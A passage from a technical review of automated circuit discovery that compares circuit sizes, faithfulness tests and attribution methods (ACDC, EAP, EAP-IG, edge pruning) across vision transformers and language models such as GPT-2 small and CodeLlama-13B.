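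| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Adding only a few components made the circuits provably robust. However, every ordinary search took less than a second, and the largest network tested was a small ResNet for 32 × 32 pixel images. ViT-B's graph has 28 times as many edges as the ResNet has filters, and each proof would have to cover a much larger network. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

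Each circuit also explains only a narrow range of inputs. For this comparison, each search used three images of the same class, and the guarantee covers only those images and tiny changes to their pixels. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the limit on these changes, $\epsilon$, was 0.015, or about four of 256 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Another photograph of a bird would differ by far more than that, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

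The tolerance is also fairly loose. For CIFAR-10 it was 2, and shifting one logit by 2 can change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 7. If the network scores "bird" at 5 and "airplane" at 4, a circuit that scores them at 3 and 4 passes the test but answers "airplane" instead of "bird". Hadad and colleagues also tried a condition that protects the correct class's lead over the runner-up. On handwritten digits, 73% of the ordinary circuits met this condition. The ordinary circuits had about 5 neurons on average, compared with 12 for the verified ones.

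### Guarantees over patched values

Hadad and colleagues' other guarantee concerns the components outside the circuit. They let these components take any values that could arise from an image within $\epsilon$ of the original, instead of setting them to zero or an average. The circuit has to stay within the tolerance for all of these values. Here the verifier gives the original image to the circuit and the altered one to the full network, which supplies the values for everything outside the circuit.

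On CIFAR-10, only 46% of the circuits found with zeros and 33% of those found with averages met this condition. But the tolerance was much stricter than before, at 0.1. The verified circuits kept 65.6 of the network's 72 filters, or 91%, so they explain little. The percentages exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

This guarantee is very different from the test in Vi-CD, where the edges outside the circuit carry activations from a picture without the object. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments, those edges carry activations from almost the same picture, so much of the evidence for the class remains. If $\epsilon$ were zero, the components outside the circuit would have their normal values, and even an empty circuit would pass. Something similar happened once in a related experiment with handwritten digits, where the search removed every component. Hadad and colleagues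 excluded that case from their results.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues also ask what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. They distinguish four kinds of minimality, from weakest to strongest. Their toy network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six units:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

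The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The network combines all six units with this operation, and the result always equals $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it gives $x_2$ for every input.

| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | $v_1, v_6$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
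| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

Testing components one at a time can miss a smaller working circuit. In the circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, removing only $v_2$ or only $v_3$ breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which works by itself.

A single greedy pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove this property for circuits that must satisfy the input and patching guarantees together, under two conditions. The range of images that supplies the patched values must include the range of inputs, and any mixture of activations from two of those images must be one that a single image could produce. The second condition is strong because later layers' activations depend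 on those of earlier layers, so combining earlier activations from one image with later activations from another may not correspond to any real input.

One way to find the smallest circuit is to look for groups of components whose removal makes the rest of the network unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each such group, so the size of the smallest set that meets this condition is a lower limit on circuit size. In the digit network with 34 neurons, checking groups of up to three took thousands of verifier calls for each image. Some of the greedy circuits matched this limit, so no smaller circuit could have met the guarantees.

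Even the strongest kind of minimality doesn't make a circuit unique. In the toy network, the circuits $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_3, v_5\}$ are both subset-minimal but share no units. An OR gate also has two equally small circuits, one for each input. Hadad and colleagues note that the result depends on the order in which the search visits components, and they fix one order for all their experiments. Their certificates show that a given circuit meets the conditions, but a search in a different order could return another circuit with the same certificate.

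## Comparing the figures with those for language models

Vi-CD's class circuits for ViT-B keep fewer than 10% of the edges. The best-known circuit for a language model keeps 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2%, so the visual circuits can look almost 50 times larger. Much of this gap comes from differences in how researchers defined the graph, which task they chose and how they tested the circuit.

### Language-model circuits from 2023 and 2024

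Conmy and colleagues found the 68 edges by running ACDC on GPT-2 small. They used 100 sentences from the Greater-Than task, in which the model has to complete a span of years with a later year. All 68 edges also belong to a 262-edge circuit that other researchers had found by hand, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of that circuit. This shows that ACDC chose sensible edges, but not that these edges can do the task alone.

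Agreement with a hand-found circuit can be a poor guide to faithfulness. Conmy and colleagues also studied a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. It has four layers, no MLP blocks and 1,377 edges.

| Circuit | Edges | Share of the graph | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 100% | 0.48 |
| Hand-found | 37 | 2.7% | −1.6 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, high threshold | 34 | 2.5% | −1.7 |
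| ACDC with logit difference | 98 | 7.1% | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, low threshold | 258 | 18.7% | 0.58 |

ACDC's smallest circuit closely matches the one found by hand, but both favour a wrong answer on average. The circuits that favour the right answer keep 7% and 19% of the edges. These percentages are much closer to the visual figures, and the graph they come from is also closer in size to the 2,041-edge graph that Vi-CD searches.

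Hanna and colleagues tested faithfulness directly on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They aimed to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with circuits containing 1–2% of its 32,491 edges. They reached 85% on every task with at most 2,000 edges (6.2%), but only by using exact patching scores or EAP-IG with KL divergence. EAP-IG with the logit difference reached only about 60% on the name task, in which the model must choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence.

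On the same task, edge pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness with 1.2% of the edges, compared with ACDC's 3.2%. Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". One circuit kept 1,041 of 3,872,820 edges, or 0.027%, and answered 79.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt included three worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model.

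These accuracies make the circuits look slightly more faithful than they are. The 1,041-edge circuit matched the model's answer on only 90% of the questions. If every answer was either "True" or "False", about 6.4% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 3.6% from wrong to right. Vi-CD's tests leave out the model's mistakes, so they couldn't detect changes from wrong to right.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't need patching or gradients. It splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen component and a remainder, then calculates how both parts pass through the later layers. This takes seconds and can treat an attention head at each token position as a separate node. The resulting circuits reproduced the models' performance on three tasks with fewer nodes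 than ACDC or EAP needed. The method works on models in which every token can attend to every other, as in a vision transformer, but Hsu and colleagues tested it only on language.

### What researchers have learned since 2025

Most of these figures describe GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. Later work compares methods on newer models and tests more than faithfulness at one circuit size. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses two scores that average over many sizes. One is higher for circuits that perform well relative to the full model, and the other measures how far their performance is from the model's. A circuit that does the task better than the model therefore does better on the first score and worse on the second. Vi-CD's accuracy test resembles the first score.

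EAP-IG had the best average performance on MIB, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. MIB notes that exact patching takes too long as models grow, so comparisons on large models have to rely on faster methods. In vision, Vi-CD's exact patching needed about a tenth as many edges as EAP-IG. The two results are compatible, since EAP-IG can be the best of the faster methods and still do worse than exact patching.

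Other researchers have kept the attribution formula and changed the backward pass. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) does this for EAP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total attribution from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1, the method worked well for both neurons and edges between heads and MLP blocks. *Matryoshka attribution* adds neurons and learned features to MIB's tests, so researchers can compare circuits built from different units on the same tasks.

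The unit also affects what a circuit can explain. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each example of six tasks in five language models, then collected the components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. With EAP-IG, the common set of heads and MLP blocks typically covered 89% of an example's circuit, but removing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. For individual neurons, the common set covered 4% of an example's circuit, and removing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by 29 percentage points more than removing another task's set.

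Vi-CD's nodes are also heads and MLP blocks, so its class circuits may contain many components that the model uses for every image. Edges could be more specific than nodes. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for different tasks usually had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.25 for nodes, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges. Removing the zebra circuit and measuring accuracy on teapots would directly test whether the circuit is specific to zebras. Zhang did something similar with circuits that included single neurons, and found that restoring a class's own circuit repaired far more damage than restoring another class's.

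The way researchers test a circuit also affects its measured accuracy. Some tests keep every outgoing edge of a node if the circuit contains at least one of them. In five language models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Accuracy can rise this much because the test keeps edges that the circuit leaves out. In GPT-2 small's graph, for example, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, and the test keeps all of them even if the circuit includes only one.

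### The figures side by side

The table covers only studies that ran a circuit with the rest of the network removed or corrupted, except for the 68-edge circuit, which is included because researchers cite it often.

| Study | Model and behaviour | Unit of the graph | Total | Kept | Test | What replaced the removed parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | GPT-2 small, later year | Edges, separate query, key and value inputs | 32,491 | 0.21% | Agreement with a hand-found circuit | Activations from a changed sentence |
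| Hanna and colleagues | GPT-2 small, six tasks | The same | 32,491 | Up to 6.2% | At least 85% of the model's performance | Activations from a changed sentence |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | GPT-2 small, right name | The same | 32,491 | 3.4% | KL divergence of 0.25 on new sentences | Activations from a changed sentence |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B, true or false | The same | 3,872,820 | 0.027% | 79.25% accuracy (model 82%) | Activations from a changed expression |
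| Żukowska and colleagues | ViT-B, object class | Edges, one shared attention input per layer | 2,041 | Under 10% | Near-perfect accuracy on the class's photographs | Activations from a photograph without the object |
| Zhang | DeiT-III, object class | Nodes, including MLP neurons | 74,160 | 15.0% | Same yes-or-no answer as the model on about 90% of images, before trimming | Average activations |
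| Anani and colleagues | ResNet-101, object class | Channels | 3,840 | 34% | 95% accuracy on the class's images (model 78%) | Zeros |
| Hamblin and colleagues | AlexNet, one early channel | Kernels | 12,864 | 0.1% | High correlation with the original activations | Zeros |

The visual studies use four different units and four different tests, so their percentages can't be ranked even against one another. Hamblin and colleagues' circuit reproduces an early channel, which is a much simpler target than an object class. For whole categories in AlexNet, circuits from different studies keep between about 5% and half of the connections. Ding and colleagues' circuits contain only 0.03% of CLIP's learned features, but they recover hardly any of the target's logit on their own.

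Among results for language models, 0.2% is unusually low, even for GPT-2 small. Anani and colleagues' certified circuits for three tasks kept 1.0–12.9% of the same graph, and *Circuit Condensation* reports a median of 7.5%. Vi-CD's figure is within this range, although the graphs differ.

### What a percentage hides

In the coarse graph that Vi-CD uses, each of the 870 edges into attention stands for 36 edges in the fine graph, while the other 1,171 edges are the same in both. A circuit with 204 coarse edges, or 10%, therefore corresponds to between 204 and 7,344 fine edges (0.6% to 23% of the fine graph), depending on how many lead into attention. If the circuit had the same proportion of these edges as the whole coarse graph, it would correspond to about 3,250 fine edges, but a search of the fine graph could probably remove many of them.

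The conversion is just as uncertain in the other direction. Bhaskar and colleagues' circuit for the name task has about 1,105 fine edges. It would take up between 1.5% of the coarse graph, if those edges overlap as much as possible, and 54%, if no two of them share a coarse edge. The 68 edges of the Greater-Than circuit can cover at most 3.3% of the coarse graph, so that circuit would probably look smaller than Vi-CD's in either graph.

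The number of bits needed to specify a circuit gives another comparison, because it depends on both the number of edges kept and the number available. The formula from the discussion of learned masks gives these upper limits:

| Circuit | Share kept | Edges kept | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 0.21% | 68 | 700 |
| Right name, GPT-2 small | 3.4% | 1,105 | 7,000 |
| True or false, CodeLlama-13B | 0.027% | 1,041 | 13,800 |
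| Object class, ViT-B, at 10% | 10% | 204 | 960 |

The ViT-B circuit has the largest percentage but needs fewer bits than two of the three language circuits. The CodeLlama circuit needs the most bits, although its percentage is the smallest. The ViT-B circuit's percentage is 48 times that of the Greater-Than circuit, but it has three times as many edges and needs 1.4 times as many bits.

None of these is the true ratio, because a coarse edge takes fewer bits to specify partly by leaving out which head uses the information, and because the circuits passed different tests. The most useful comparison would be to run the same search on GPT-2 small's coarse graph, which would take about 20 minutes per task at the rate of Bhaskar and colleagues' ACDC run. Conmy and colleagues did something close to this for the name task by merging each head's query, key and value inputs, and their search took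 eight minutes.

### A changed word and a missing animal

The tasks differ as much as the graphs. In the Greater-Than task, the corrupted sentence differs from the clean one only in the last two digits of the starting year. Both sentences have the same grammar and describe the same kind of event, so a search can discard the edges that process these features. The circuit only has to account for how the model uses those two digits.

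Removing a zebra from a photograph changes far more. A zebra that fills a quarter of a 14 × 14 grid covers 49 patches, and its stripes, legs, outline and head disappear together. The zebras also differ in size, position and pose, while the sentences follow a few templates. A class circuit has to include the edges that matter on average across all the photographs, so one would expect it to be larger even if vision transformers were as easy to divide into circuits as language models.

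Results for language models suggest that the variety of the inputs matters. When all the sentences in the name task came from one template, ACDC and EAP did about as well as edge pruning except in very small circuits. With 30 templates, edge pruning found much more faithful circuits, and ACDC's smallest circuits did worse than guessing between the two names. Hanna and colleagues' largest circuits were for naming the category of an object, such as "gems" for diamonds, where the content varies more than in the Greater-Than task. Those two tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

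A visual task more like the language tasks might use computer-generated zebras in a fixed pose, with and without stripes. If its circuits were much smaller than Vi-CD's, the choice of task would explain part of the difference. One could also make the language task broader, for example by asking a model to recognise the topic of varied paragraphs after replacing everything related to that topic.

### Why EAP beat ACDC on text but failed on images

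Syed and colleagues reported in 2023 that EAP outperformed ACDC. In ViT-B, however, EAP was barely better than choosing edges at random, while Vi-CD, a version of ACDC, worked well. The two studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

Syed and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the edges of hand-found circuits above other edges. EAP scored best on two of three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence scored best on the third. The documentation task shows that a circuit can closely match a hand-found one and still produce the wrong answer.

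When Bhaskar and colleagues tested faithfulness instead, ACDC also beat EAP in a language model. They compared circuits with 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges on the name task. If the full model were certain of the right name, a KL divergence of $d$ would mean that the circuit typically gave that name a probability of $e^{-d}$.

| Method | KL divergence | Corresponding probability of the right name |
|---|---|---|
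| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 78% |
| Guessing between the two names | 0.69 | 50% |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 40% |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3% |

More data didn't help EAP, whose divergence was 3.78 with 100,000 sentences. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP failed even more clearly on subject-verb agreement. Its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP block. Many of the edges it selected had no connection to the input, and removing them left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty.

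EAP's poor result on images therefore has a precedent. But it did well on some language tasks, and on the Greater-Than task it still gave respectable results with 0.5% of the edges. In ViT-B it stayed close to random at every circuit size. This difference could have several causes, which no published study appears to have separated.

The leading error in EAP's estimates grows with the square of the change in an activation, so doubling the change doubles the error relative to the estimate. Removing an animal from an image probably changes many activations more than changing one word in a sentence does. Researchers could test whether larger corruptions make EAP less accurate by comparing its scores with those from exact patching, first with only a zebra's stripes painted out and then with the whole zebra removed.

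Saturation can make an edge's gradient on the clean image close to zero even when the edge matters. EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging gradients, and it did better than EAP in ViT-B throughout. That fits this explanation, although averaging also corrects gradients that are too large. Any saturation must come from inside the network, because Żukowska and colleagues applied EAP to the logit rather than the probability. Using the probability would have added another source of saturation. If a model gives "zebra" a probability of 99%, for example, the gradient of that probability with respect to the zebra logit is only about 0.01.

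There is better evidence that gradients in vision transformers are unreliable, whatever the reason. Correcting the backward pass made Kim and colleagues' circuits of learned features much more faithful in all three of their models. Nobody appears to have tried this correction, or the similar ones for language models, on Vi-CD's graph.

Hanna and colleagues ran EAP on the fine graph, where each edge enters a single query, key or value. In Vi-CD's graph, patching one edge changes queries, keys and values together. Attention multiplies queries by keys, so the gradient estimate can be wrong when both change. Suppose a query and a key are both 2 on the clean image and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching only the query changes their product from 4 to 0, and the gradient predicts this change of −4 exactly. Patching both also changes the product by −4, but the gradient predicts $-2 \times 2 - 2 \times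 2 = -8$, twice the true change.

The error is much smaller if the sender supplies only part of the query and key. If patching lowers both from 2 to 1.8, the true change is −0.76 and the estimate is −0.8. The shared input could distort the scores of a few dominant senders, but it probably doesn't explain the whole failure. Running EAP on ViT-B's fine graph would test this directly and needs only a few passes through the network.

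Żukowska and colleagues scored edges by the target logit for EAP and EAP-IG, but by the target logit difference for Vi-CD. If that difference compares the target with other classes, the two scores favor different edges. An edge that raises all 1,000 logits by the same large amount doesn't change the classification, but EAP would rank it highly because it raises the target logit, and it would take up space in the circuit. Repeating EAP with the target logit minus the average logit would remove this problem.

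EAP's failure on verb agreement suggests checking whether its circuits in ViT-B are also cut off from the input. In the coarse graph, only 25 edges start at the embedded image. A circuit that contains none of them receives no information from the clean photograph, so its output is exactly what the model gives for the inpainted one. A random 10% of the edges would miss all 25 only about 7% of the time. Inspecting the edges that EAP selected would show whether it missed them, without running the model again.
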